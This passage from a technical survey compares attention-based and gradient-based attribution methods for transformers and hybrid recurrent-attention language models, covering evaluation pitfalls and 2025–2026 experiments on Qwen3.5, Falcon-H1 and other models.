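where $z$ is the output and $\widetilde{\nabla}$ is a gradient computed with altered rules at the nonlinear steps. A single backward pass is enough, whereas integrated gradients may need hundreds. The calculation also produces a relevance score for every intermediate vector, so, unlike integrated gradients on the input tokens, it can show which positions and layers the influence passed through.

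The altered rules are choices, and they don't capture all influence. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026), which uses AttnLRP, leaves out the bias terms (constants that a layer adds regardless of the input) because they hold no information about the input. Leaving them out can matter when an output has flattened out. In the earlier example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, the whole output at $x = 2$ comes from the constant 1. Relevance propagation without bias terms would therefore give the input a score of 0, the same as the plain gradient, while integrated gradients gives it 1.

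*Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that LRP has been missing the relevance that belongs to positional information, which tells the model where each token stands in the text. Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, raise the practical objection that AttnLRP needs new rules whenever the model or its implementation changes. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) avoids much of this work by applying the rules to the graph of operations that software already builds to compute gradients.

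### What the methods compute in a single layer

For a simple enough transformer, one can write down exactly what each kind of explanation measures. Lopardo and colleagues did this for a text classifier with one attention layer and a linear output layer. With one head, the gradient for token $t$ is

$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t\left[\,W_v^\top W_\ell^\top + \frac{W_\ell\,(v_t - \bar v)}{\sqrt{d}}\; W_k^\top q\,\right]$$

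where $e_t$ is the token's embedding, $v_t$ its value vector, $\bar v$ the weighted average of all the value vectors, $q$ the query and $d$ the length of the query. $W_v$ and $W_k$ produce the values and keys, and $W_\ell$ is the output layer. The first term in the brackets is the direct route, where a change in the token changes its value vector. The other is the route through the weights, where a change in the token alters its key and so the share that it gets.

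Both terms are multiplied by $\alpha_t$, so a token with almost no weight has almost no gradient. Lopardo and colleagues think this partly explains why attention and gradients correlate. But the brackets also contain the output layer, which the attention weight does not reflect. Two tokens with equal weights can push the output in opposite directions. If $W_\ell v_t = 0$, the token's value vector contributes nothing to the output.

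They also analysed LIME, an explanation method that removes random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. For a long text in which no word is repeated, its score for the word at position $t$ is approximately

$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\, W_\ell\,(\alpha_t v_t - \tilde\alpha_t \tilde v_t)$$

where $\tilde\alpha_t$ and $\tilde v_t$ are the weight and value that an unknown-word token would have in the same place. This is close to what Kobayashi and colleagues measure, except that it has a sign, includes the output layer and subtracts a baseline. As with integrated gradients, the scores depend on what stands in for a missing word.

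The LIME formula leaves out the route through the weights. This is reasonable if each token has only a small share of the attention, because removing one then hardly changes the others' shares. The theorem assumes this by limiting how much any token's weight can exceed the rest as the text grows. That assumption is harder to justify when an attention sink takes a large share of the attention.

Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME give more useful insights than attention weights. Their formulas show what the weights miss, but not which method best answers a given question. The network they analyze has no residual stream or feed-forward layers, and they warn that approximation errors could build up over several layers. For real language models, the formulas are best read as a list of ways attention weights can fail as explanations even in the simplest case.

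### Attribution graphs and fixed attention

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which are meant to show the intermediate steps between a prompt and a language model's output. The researchers train a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers, made of features that tend to respond to recognisable patterns in the text. For a given prompt, they record the real attention weights and hold them fixed, so that the effect of one feature on the next is a simple sum over the routes between them. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a graph can show "Dallas" activating features for Texas, which help to produce "Austin".

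These graphs follow influence through value vectors and feed-forward layers, which rollout can't do. They can show what a head carried from one position to another, but they omit how the attention weights arose, so they don't show why the head read from there. Choi and colleagues left out the same step in RETAIN, and so did Jain and Wallace when they computed gradients. Methods that leave it out assign no influence to a token whose only effect is to stop the model from attending to another token.

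*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* addresses the missing part. Its method, ACC++, takes one large attention weight and asks which earlier components caused it. Before the softmax, the score that position $d$ gives position $s$ is

$$x_d^\top\, \Omega\, x_s = \sum_k (x_d^\top u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k^\top x_s)$$

where $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the residual streams at the two positions and $\Omega$ combines the head's query and key matrices. The right-hand side splits the score into separate directions, $u_k$ at one position matched with $v_k$ at the other, each with a strength $\sigma_k$. Since each residual stream is itself a sum of what earlier components added, the score splits further into one part for each component and direction.

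ACC++ ranks these parts by integrated gradients and removes them, highest-ranked first, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed parts are its explanation of the weight. It then repeats the process for any earlier heads among them, working back towards the input.

An older version of the method produced graphs too large to read. The newer version shrank the average graph from 688 components and 7,086 connections to 87 components and 215 connections on a task where Gemma-2 2B, an open language model, has to work out which of two people receives something. The researchers then used a language model to describe the connections in words and tested whether each description picked out the right examples better than chance. The descriptions passed this test for 63% of the connections in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Gemma-2 2B is the largest of the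 three, so connections may be harder to describe in bigger models.

They also traced the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2 2B. In their graph, one head moves information about "state" to the word "containing", and another step then matches "containing" with "Dallas". An attribution graph with fixed attention would include the information these heads moved but not the matching that made them attend to those words.

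ACC++ explains attention weights, and removing a part to lower a weight may not change the model's answer. In the task about two people, however, removing connections often measurably affected performance. The method also traces backwards only through attention heads. When it reaches a feed-forward layer, it shows what that layer contributed but not which inputs it used.

### Separating attention from feed-forward layers

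Suzuki and colleagues measure the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer separately. They first apply integrated gradients to the attention part, to score how much each incoming token vector contributes to each head's output. They then apply it to the rest of the layer, to score how much each head's output contributes to the layer's final vector. Multiplying the two and adding over the heads should give roughly the same result as applying integrated gradients to the whole layer at once:

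$$\sum_h C^{\text{att}}_{i \to j,\,h}\; C^{\text{ff}}_{h \to j} \approx C^{\text{layer}}_{i \to j}$$

Here $C$ is the share of the change in the output that comes from a given input, so the shares for each final vector add up to 1.

In a test of BERT on 1,700 newspaper sentences, how closely the two sets of shares matched depended heavily on the baseline. When the baseline for every token was the vector of the token being explained, the average distance between the two sets was 0.214 (0 means identical). When the baseline for the whole layer was all-zero vectors, the smallest distance was 0.769. Suzuki and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly, because the baseline also changes the whole-layer shares.

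The residual stream probably explains part of the difference. The second step of the two-step calculation changes only the heads' outputs and keeps the residual stream vector fixed, so it leaves out what a token passes directly to its own position. The whole-layer calculation includes this contribution when the baseline is zero. With the other baseline, the token being explained doesn't change along the interpolation path, so its own contribution is zero in both calculations. The better match with that baseline therefore covers only contributions from other tokens.

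## Attention against other attributions in large language models, 2025 and 2026

Llama-3.1-8B, a small open language model, computes 1,024 attention weights from each token to every earlier token, one for each of 32 heads in 32 layers. Averaging them treats all heads as equally informative. Since 2025, researchers have used ablation and similar interventions to identify which heads are more informative. The resulting attributions have outperformed plain gradients in several tests, although few of the tests included integrated gradients.

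### Learning how much to trust each head

The method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, called AT2, gives every head a coefficient. Let $A_{\ell h}(s)$ be the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to a piece of the prompt $s$, such as a word or a sentence, averaged over the tokens of the response. The score of that piece is

$$\tau(s) = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(s)$$

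where the coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$ are the same for every prompt.

To find the coefficients, the researchers start with a prompt and the model's own response. They hide each token of the prompt with probability one half, by stopping every head from attending to it, and record how likely the model is to produce the same response. They do this 32 times for each of 2,000 prompts. Then they adjust the coefficients until the total score of the visible tokens rises and falls with the probability of the response as closely as possible.

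AT2 uses attention weights to predict an attribution, which is a weaker assumption than treating the weights themselves as an attribution. It fits its coefficients to the effect of hiding a token from every head. Hiding the token this way blocks all its routes to the response, so the effect reflects the token's total influence, including what the weights don't show.

In one example, Phi-3.5-mini read a report of an American football game and had to give the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. It answered 21 yards and listed all three of his distances. A head in layer 19 attended to "27", "21" and "25" in the report, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to words that seem unrelated. The average attention over all heads was highest on an apparently arbitrary token.

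The researchers tested AT2 on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They removed the five highest-scoring pieces of text and measured how much the probability of the response fell. They also checked whether the scores correctly ranked the effects of new random ablations. AT2 consistently beat both average attention and the size of the gradient. It did about as well as fitting a new set of scores to each response, which takes at least 32 model runs per response. Coefficients trained on general instructions worked about as well as those trained on the task itself.

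Training takes 64,000 runs of the model but is done only once. Explaining a response then takes less than half the time of a single run and about an eighth of the time of the backward pass that a gradient requires.

AT2 had an advantage in these tests because it learned from ablations and the researchers also judged it by ablations. They didn't compare it with integrated gradients, and their gradient baseline discarded the sign. The results are good evidence that attention weights contain enough information to predict the effects of ablation, but much weaker evidence that attention beats the best gradient methods.

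The paper also points out that attention weights capture the effect of each token separately but not the interactions between tokens. It adds that the weights relate to every word the model might produce next, not only the one it does produce. Ding, Xu and Koehn raised this problem for translation systems in 2019.

### A single head chosen by intervention

In extractive question answering, a model copies its answer from a document. Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, needed only one attention head to find where in the document the answer came from.

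They collected 1,000 factual questions from an existing dataset and used Llama-3-70B to generate a context for each. They changed the answer in the context, for example by placing Seattle's Space Needle in New York. A model that answers "New York" must have used the context. They then ran the model on an unrelated context, copied the output of one head from that run into the original run, and measured how much the probability of the answer fell. Replacing about ten heads lowered the average probability to below 5%. From these heads, they chose one whose attention was concentrated on the answer in the context, which in Vicuna-7B was head 30 in layer 18.

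To attribute a new answer, they take the sentences where this head's attention peaks as each word of the answer appears. On several question-answering datasets, this found the annotated source more often than a gradient method, a sentence-similarity model, or asking the model to name its own source. This is partly a test of plausibility, but for longer answers they also removed the chosen sentences and measured how much the answer's probability fell. The head again did well against the other methods.

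The head is less reliable when the model doesn't use the context. The researchers replaced some answers in the contexts with meaningless tokens such as "-", which made the model answer from memory. The head still attended strongly to the replacement token. Its attention can therefore show where the model would copy an answer from, but not whether the model copied anything.

### Comparison with random words

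A raw average of all the attention heads did surprisingly well in *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026). The evaluation covered seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four tasks: film-review sentences (SST-2), full film reviews (IMDb), sentence pairs (e-SNLI) and news topics (AG News).

For each text, they kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, removed the rest, and calculated how much of the prediction survived:

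$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(\text{kept}) - s(\text{empty})}{s(\text{full}) - s(\text{empty})}$$

where $s$ is the model's score for its original prediction. They repeated this with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. The win rate is the share of random sets that the highlighted tokens beat, so a useless explanation scores about 50%.

Their example is the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model rates as positive with a score of 0.78. With no text, the score is 0.50. If keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, retention is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 79%.

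When the researchers deleted all the words a method hadn't selected, attention beat plain gradients on SST-2 in all seven models. Attention was only modestly better than random words, with an average win rate of 57%, and gradients were slightly worse, at 47%. Across all models and tasks, 18 of the 56 explanations did worse than random, 14 of them from gradients and four from attention. In several film-review sentences, gradients had selected the word "a" and none of the adjectives.

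Attention also did better than gradients on sentence pairs in six of the seven models. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, where gradients had a win rate of 97.2%, the highest in the study. The two methods were closer on full reviews.

The researchers then removed words differently, by replacing the unwanted tokens with tokens from other texts, after filtering out any that might reveal the label. This keeps the text at its original length but makes it nonsensical. The table shows how attention's win rate changed in some cases.

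| Model and task | Other words deleted | Other words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, sentence pairs | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, full reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full reviews | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-7B, review sentences | 62.2% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sentence pairs | 77.3% | 77.5% |

For Llama-3.2-3B on sentence pairs, attention did far better than random when words were deleted but worse than random when they were replaced. Gradients on the same model and task hardly changed, going from 83.7% to 83.4%. A study that only deleted words would have found attention slightly better than gradients, while one that only replaced them would have found gradients far better.

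This case is extreme. Changing the method moved attention across the researchers' 55% threshold for positive evidence in five of the 28 combinations of model and task. The median gap was small on the shorter texts. The wording of the prompt also mattered. Attention's win rate on GPT-2 ranged from 43.4% to 72.7% across five prompts for SST-2.

Basu and Chakraborty left integrated gradients out of these comparisons, citing the memory it needs on models with 7 billion parameters or more, but they ran it on the much smaller BERT. The words it selected preserved the prediction better than those selected by attention on SST-2 (0.49 against 0.40) and e-SNLI (0.41 against 0.35), but much worse on IMDb (0.15 against 0.39). Even on SST-2, the words selected by integrated gradients were never better than random words by a statistically significant margin.

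### A password hidden in irrelevant text

Another way to test an attribution is to build a prompt where the relevant words are known in advance. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (NeurIPS 2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid a made-up password in a long passage of unrelated text and asked the model for it. They counted only the password sentence, the question and the opening instructions as relevant. A method's hit ratio is the share of its total score that falls on the relevant tokens.

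They tested seven existing methods and one of their own. The table shows results for two models at different prompt lengths.

| Method | Llama-2-7B, 1,000 tokens | Llama-2-7B, 4,000 tokens | Mistral-7B, 1,000 tokens | Mistral-7B, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for every token | 7.5% | 1.9% | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| Size of the gradient | 11.5% | 2.3% | 10.2% | 1.2% |
| Gradient times embedding | 12.2% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 1.8% |
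| TokenSHAP (estimated Shapley values) | 17.7% | 5.2% | 15.5% | 3.7% |
| AtMan (changes attention to one token at a time) | 19.9% | 4.3% | 20.2% | 3.1% |
| AT2 | 21.2% | 6.6% | 20.4% | 5.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 41.8% | 18.8% | 45.3% | 15.4% |

The paper credits the gradient-times-embedding method to Sundararajan and colleagues (2017), but the method uses the plain gradient at the real input, not integrated gradients.

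Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing methods break down on long prompts. The totals do fall, but much of the fall comes from the larger number of irrelevant tokens. About 75 tokens are relevant in the Llama-2 prompts. On average, AT2 gives a relevant token about 3.3 times the score of an irrelevant one in 1,000-token prompts, and about 3.7 times in 4,000-token prompts. AT2 therefore separates the two groups no worse in the longer prompts, but the small scores on thousands of irrelevant tokens add up.

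The hit ratio also doesn't measure how the score is divided among the relevant tokens. A method that put its whole score on the opening instructions would get 100% even though it gave the password no score. Adding the same amount to every token's score would lower the hit ratio without changing the tokens' ranking.

In a separate test, the researchers removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long documents and asked Qwen3-14B questions about what was left. With half of the tokens removed, the model answered 81.2% of questions correctly when tokens were ranked by AT2 and 79.6% when they were ranked by the size of the gradient. With 95% removed, the figures were 36.2% and 10.1%. AT2's advantage was large only when very few tokens remained.

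Their own method also uses attention. For each token $i$, it adds an amount $\alpha_i$ to the token's attention score in every head and layer, and then adjusts these amounts to minimise

$$-\log p_\alpha(y) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i)$$

where $p_\alpha(y)$ is the probability of the answer with the additions in place and $\sigma$ squeezes each amount into the range from 0 to 1. The first term rewards additions that make the answer more likely, and the second discourages unnecessary ones. The final amounts are the attribution.

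This method shows which tokens would make the answer more likely if the model attended to them more. In the password test, those are also the tokens the model needs. In other cases, a model might already rely so heavily on a word that attending to it more would not make the answer more likely. The method is also slower than AT2 because each explanation takes 50 to 200 optimisation steps.

### What happens when attention shifts

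Changing a model's attention can change its answer. When Zhang and colleagues put three contradictory passwords in a prompt, the model favored the first. Increasing its attention to the sentence with the second password raised that password's probability from about 14% to about 40% and changed the model's answer. Basu and colleagues studied cases where the model was answering from memory. When they increased attention to the answer in the context, the model switched to that answer in 92% of cases.

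Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, got a different result with articles, prepositions and punctuation. They suspected that these function words help a model carry context across a sentence. Prepositions seemed to matter in OPT-1.3B. Replacing those in the 50 tokens before a target word lowered the word's probability by 0.094, compared with 0.063 for replacing the same number of content words.

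They then increased attention to all function words in every head and layer. At a distance of five tokens, average attention to these words rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B (from 0.0113 to 0.0131) and by 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B. If the amount of attention determined how much function words helped, the models should have used earlier context better. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B improved at short distances and got worse at longer ones, with almost no net effect. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to five percentage points, but that result comes from only two random seeds.

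Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words contribute through the information in their hidden states rather than through the attention they receive. This fits the earlier finding that an attention weight doesn't account for the vector it multiplies. But the experiment doesn't show that the original weights were irrelevant, because a model can depend on its current level of attention without benefiting from more. The change in attention was also much less targeted than in the password experiment. Since the weights sum to 1, attending more to every comma and preposition leaves less attention for everything else. Dangal and Shakya also confirmed the increase only at a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results are for distances of 40 or more.

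They also compared how quickly attention fades with distance and how well models retrieve a fact. At 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name above three distractors in 84.0% of trials, against 58.5% for LLaMA-3.2-1B. They present this as the opposite of what would be expected from fading attention. But attention faded less in OPT-1.3B, so we would expect it to score higher if attention mattered. Their conclusion is better supported by the rise in OPT-1.3B's score from 36.0% to 84.0% as the distance grew from 10 to 80 tokens, even though its average attention fell. However, the spacing between the facts also changed, which may have made the task easier.

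### Attention maps and correct answers in vision-language models

People sometimes use attention maps to decide whether to trust a model's answer. If a vision–language model attends to one compact region of an image, its answer may seem more reliable. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, which have 3 to 7 billion parameters.

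Across 3,090 examples, how spread out the attention was and how many separate regions it covered had almost no correlation with a correct answer (−0.012 and 0.001). A classifier trained on a set of features from the attention maps predicted correctness only 52% to 55% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. A more detailed classifier using all 32 layers of attention reached an AUC of 0.725, so the maps contain some information about correctness, but a simple classifier using one layer's hidden states reached 0.956.

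Attention still mattered to the answers. Hiding the 30% of image patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. Showing that the maps had picked out the right patches would also require knowing how much hiding the same number of random patches lowers accuracy.

These results are a good reason not to treat a sharp attention map as a sign of a correct answer, but they provide little evidence about whether the map is a faithful explanation. If a model used only the part of an image showing a dog and answered "cat", a map highlighting the dog would correctly explain a wrong answer.

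### Why the evaluations disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers remove words. A sentence reduced to "gorgeous seductive" is unlike most text a model has seen, and so is one padded with words from other texts. In a small test of GPT-2 on SST-2, Basu and Chakraborty found that attention had a higher win rate than gradients (59.8% against 52.8%) when they deleted the other words, but a lower one (12.9% against 22.0%) when they replaced those words with an unknown-word marker.

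Comparing the chosen words with random ones helps, because removing almost anything can damage an output. In one evaluation of reasoning steps, removing the steps that seemed important to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave a score of 0.95 on a standard faithfulness measure, but these steps beat random ones only 19% of the time. Random baselines don't solve the whole problem, because the words that do best in a deletion test may not do best in a replacement test.

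The share of tokens kept also matters. On German texts, GPT-2's gradients had a higher win rate than attention when the researchers kept 10% of the tokens (54.5% against 47.2%). When they kept half, attention had a much higher win rate than gradients (66.6% against 42.0%).

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a less obvious version of this problem in tests that keep each token with a probability equal to its score. If one method scores three words 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, both rank the words identically, but the test keeps an average of 1.2 words for the first method and 2.4 for the second. The second may look better at preserving the output only because the test keeps more of the input.

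Their solution is to raise each method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $m$ is the number of words, $s_i$ is the score of word $i$ and $\pi$ is the share to keep. In the example, a power of about 4.45 turns the second set of scores into 0.63, 0.37 and 0.20, so that both methods keep 1.2 words. Repeating the test for different values of $\pi$ shows whether a method is better at finding a few essential words or at covering everything that matters.

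Huang and Chan also distinguish between letting the model recompute its attention after words are removed and holding the original weights fixed. The choice can change the result for a token that works by drawing attention away from others. In the switching example used earlier, removing token 2 raises the output from 0.1 to 0.5 if the network recomputes its weights, but leaves it at 0.1 if the weights stay fixed.

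One score per word can't describe how words work together. For example, a model may need to see only one of two statements if each gives the answer, but need both if it has to combine them to work out the answer.

| | Either statement is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Output with both statements | 1 | 1 |
| Output with one statement | 1 | 0 |
| Output with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out score of each statement | 0 | 1 |
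| Best additive score from random ablations | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Random ablations, like those used to train AT2, give both statements a score of 0.5 in each passage, although the passages work in opposite ways. Leave-one-out, which removes one sentence at a time, distinguishes the passages but suggests that neither statement matters in the first. An attribution that does well on random-ablation tests may therefore do badly on leave-one-out tests without being wrong about the model.

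### What a fair comparison would require

A fair test would first fix the question, such as which words, if removed, would make a particular answer less likely. Each method would then explain the same answer from the same model by selecting the same number of words, with randomly chosen words as a baseline. Researchers should remove words in at least two ways and report the results separately. They should also remove words both singly and in groups, since the results can differ even when every measurement is correct.

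The test also needs to remove words in a way that is independent of how each method works. AT2 learns from hiding tokens, so a test that hides tokens favours it. Setting embeddings to zero favours integrated gradients with a zero baseline. Researchers who use some examples to choose a head or fit coefficients should test on other examples and other tasks, and should tune the competing methods to a similar extent.

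Above all, the comparison should include integrated gradients. Huang and Chan test both integrated gradients and raw attention on Llama and Mistral models, along with their own method, which combines gradients with attention. Their method did well when they removed the important words, but no method was consistently best when they kept only those words. However, their attention baseline uses only the last layer, and they remove words by setting embeddings to zero. Comparing integrated gradients with a calibrated method such as AT2, using several ways of removing words, would be more informative.

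## Hybrid models bring the recurrent state back, 2025 and 2026

The models in these comparisons were transformers. Many newer language models are hybrids, which combine a few ordinary attention layers with many layers that keep a fixed-size recurrent state. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (Bandarkar, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the leading design among the best open-weight models, including Kimi K3 and the Qwen, Nemotron and MiniMax families.

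Hybrids exist mainly to save time and memory. An ordinary attention layer keeps a KV cache, which stores a key and a value for every token the layer has processed. The cache grows with the text, and doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the work of comparing tokens. A recurrent layer does the same amount of work for each token however long the text is. On retrieval tests with 64,000 tokens, a hybrid version of IBM's Granite 4.0 took 13.5 hours, while the attention-only version took 61.5.

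### How a recurrent layer stores the past

The recurrent layer in Qwen3.5 is called Gated DeltaNet. Its state is a matrix $S_t$. Each token supplies a key $k_t$, a value $v_t$, a query $q_t$ and two gates between 0 and 1, $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, write the update and the output as

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t.$$

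The gate $\alpha_t$ shrinks the whole state, much as an LSTM's forget gate does. The bracketed term erases some of what the state holds under the current key, and the last term writes the new value under that key. Multiplying the state by a query reads out the values stored under keys similar to the query.

Because the matrix has a fixed size, keys start to overlap as the text gets longer. Suppose the layer stores $v_1$ under $k_1$ and then $v_2$ under $k_2$. Both gates are 1, and the keys have length 1 and a dot product of 0.6. Reading with $k_2$ gives exactly $v_2$, but reading with $k_1$ gives $0.64\,v_1 + 0.6\,v_2$. A KV cache would hold both values separately.

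Mamba-2, another common recurrent layer, has the simpler rule $S_t = \gamma_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$, which shrinks the old state and adds to it without erasing anything in particular. Developers combine these layers with attention in various proportions:

| Model | Recurrent layer | Recurrent layers per attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Gated DeltaNet | 3 |
| OLMo-Hybrid | A variant of Gated DeltaNet | 3 |
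| Ring-mini-linear-2.0 | Lightning Attention 2 | 4 |
| Jamba | Mamba | 7 |
| Granite-4.0-H-Micro | Mamba-2 | 9 |
| Falcon-H1 | Mamba | Both kinds side by side in each block |

Wang and colleagues trained 72 models to compare such choices. The proportion of attention layers made little difference to general language modelling, but models with a higher proportion recalled details from the text better. The team recommends three to six recurrent layers for each attention layer.

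### The 2017 argument applies again

Sundararajan and colleagues objected that a token in an LSTM with attention could also affect the output through the memory cell and the hidden state. The same objection applies almost unchanged to a hybrid model, where the state matrix takes the place of those two.

The recurrence is also harder to avoid than it was in 2017. The early classifiers had one recurrent network below one attention layer. Qwen3.5-9B has 24 recurrent layers and 8 attention layers, with three recurrent layers before each attention layer, so even the first attention layer receives vectors that already mix information from different tokens. Attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers, would cover only a quarter of the layers that move information between tokens.

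In Falcon-H1, attention and recurrence run in parallel, which fits the 2017 list of separate influences more literally than an LSTM did. In *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared this arrangement with a sequential one in small models they trained themselves. The attention and Mamba layers produced similar outputs when they ran in sequence but much less similar outputs when they ran in parallel, especially in the early and middle layers. A heatmap of the attention half therefore represents a parallel block poorly. Similar outputs wouldn't make the heatmap reliable either, because two layers can produce similar vectors from different tokens.

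Bandarkar and colleagues found that attention layers in hybrids put a larger share of their weight on recent tokens than those in comparable transformers do. The hybrid's recurrent layers could be carrying information from distant text, so someone comparing the attention heatmaps could underestimate how much the hybrid relies on that text. Bandarkar and colleagues warn that attribution from attention weights alone may not be entirely faithful.

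Two studies from late 2026 changed what each kind of layer in a hybrid can pass on. They provide better evidence of how much an attention heatmap leaves out, which none of the work above shows.

### Keeping one memory and resetting the other

In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026), Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues split each prompt into a context and a question. They run the model on the context, save its attention cache and recurrent state, then keep only one of the two while the model processes the question and generates an answer.

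They tested nine models on four tasks. The model had to look up a value in a dictionary of 15 to 30 entries, name the item at a given position in a short list, answer in the language the context requested, or speak as a character such as a pirate. Each cell below gives the score with both memories, then with only the attention cache, then with only the recurrent state.

| Model | Dictionary | List position | Language | Character |
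|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100%, 89%, 0% | 100%, 98%, 0% | 97%, 1%, 70% | 69%, 14%, 49% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100%, 99%, 0% | 100%, 100%, 0% | 99%, 8%, 83% | 74%, 31%, 66% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 99%, 94%, 0% | 95%, 91%, 0% | 94%, 0%, 77% | 99%, 14%, 80% |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 100%, 64%, 0% | 96%, 83%, 0% | 94%, 1%, 79% | 71%, 6%, 28% |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 100%, 85%, 0% | 100%, 96%, 2% | 96%, 25%, 41% | 80%, 33%, 18% |

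None of the nine models could retrieve exact items with only the recurrent state. Most could still retrieve items with only the attention cache, but they ignored the requested language. The split is less clear in the larger Falcon models. Falcon-H1-34B followed the language instruction 25% of the time with only the attention cache, and both it and Falcon-H1-7B stayed in character slightly better with the cache than with the recurrent state.

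A score of zero could mean that the state never reached the model. Afendulev and colleagues found that much public software silently ignores a restored recurrent state when processing several tokens at once, so they checked in each model that restoring the state changed the output. The language scores are further evidence that the state reached the model.

A more serious concern is that a model doesn't normally have one memory full and the other empty, so this unusual combination may have caused some of the failures. To address this, the researchers took two contexts, each with its own dictionary and language instruction, paired the attention cache from one with the recurrent state from the other, and asked for a value. All nine models gave the value from the context that supplied the attention cache. The language of the answer matched the context that supplied the recurrent state every time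 in Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, 87% to 89% of the time in Falcon-H1-7B, and about 72% of the time in Falcon-H1-34B. The mixture is still artificial, but both memories come from complete contexts, so this is stronger evidence than the resets.

Another test separates knowing an instruction from following it. The context contains an instruction to answer only in, say, French, and the question is which language the model should use. With only the attention cache, Qwen3.5-9B named the language in English 90% of the time and in the language itself 5% of the time, so it could retrieve the instruction but rarely followed it. With only the recurrent state, the figures were 10% and 95%.

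Afendulev and colleagues conclude that the recurrent state is not an addressable memory, meaning one from which the model can retrieve a specific item. The lookup results support this, but the state does retain some information about individual words. In one test, the context listed words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", and the model was asked whether "sleep" was among them. With only the recurrent state, Qwen3.5-4B wrongly answered yes for 87% of related words that weren't in the list, compared with 10% of unrelated ones. It also answered yes for 98% of the words that were in the list. Overlapping keys would produce this confusion, although the experiment doesn't establish that they caused it. Not all larger models behaved this way. Qwen3.5-27B had a false recognition rate of 29% with either memory.

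### Recurrent layers build attention's query

An attention layer needs a query to look something up. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) traces where that query comes from. Its prompts contain eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", followed by a question about one of the keys. Each prompt ends with the start of the answer, "The value of mango is", so that the next word is the value.

In Qwen3.5-9B, the lookup first succeeds at layer 19, an attention layer the researchers call the reader. They tested each group of three recurrent layers by copying its output at the last token from a prompt about one key into a prompt about another, leaving the receiving prompt's dictionary and question unchanged. Copying the output of the group just before the reader made the model answer the source prompt's question in 99% of cases, and the reader's attention moved to the matching entry. Copying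 the output of any other group had no effect.

That group works mainly by shaping the reader's query. With the group in place, the reader gave the right entry about 230 times as much attention as a typical other entry. When Zeng and colleagues recomputed the query without the group, the ratio fell to about 4, and the right entry came first in only about half the prompts. When they recomputed the dictionary's keys instead, the ratio stayed at about 120 and the right entry always came first.

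They also copied only the recurrent states of the three layers, taken just before the last token, and let the receiving model process that token itself. This also redirected 99% of the answers, so the recurrent state carried the identity of the queried key. It only had to carry this information a short distance, because the key also appears in the supplied start of the answer, just before the value.

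This mechanism seems fairly general. When the researchers replaced the corresponding layers of Granite4.0-7B with those of Qwen3.5-9B, using linear maps to connect the two models, Granite answered 94% of the questions correctly. Without any replacement, it answered none correctly. The reverse swap worked much less well, reaching 46%, compared with 35% when they only removed Qwen's layers.

A drop in accuracy after removing layers is weak evidence that those layers carry essential information between tokens. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell to 1% without its first group of recurrent layers, but when Zeng and colleagues replaced the group with a linear map that processes each token separately, the model lost no accuracy on this task. The same caution applies to Lee and colleagues' finding that removing the first block of a hybrid did the most damage to recall.

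One study finds that the recurrent state can't retrieve anything, and the other finds that it directs retrieval. These findings are compatible because they concern different information. The state can carry the key "mango" for a few tokens without holding the value "wood". Afendulev and colleagues reset the recurrent state before the question, so the recurrent layers could still build a query from the question's words.

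### Facts, instructions and questions

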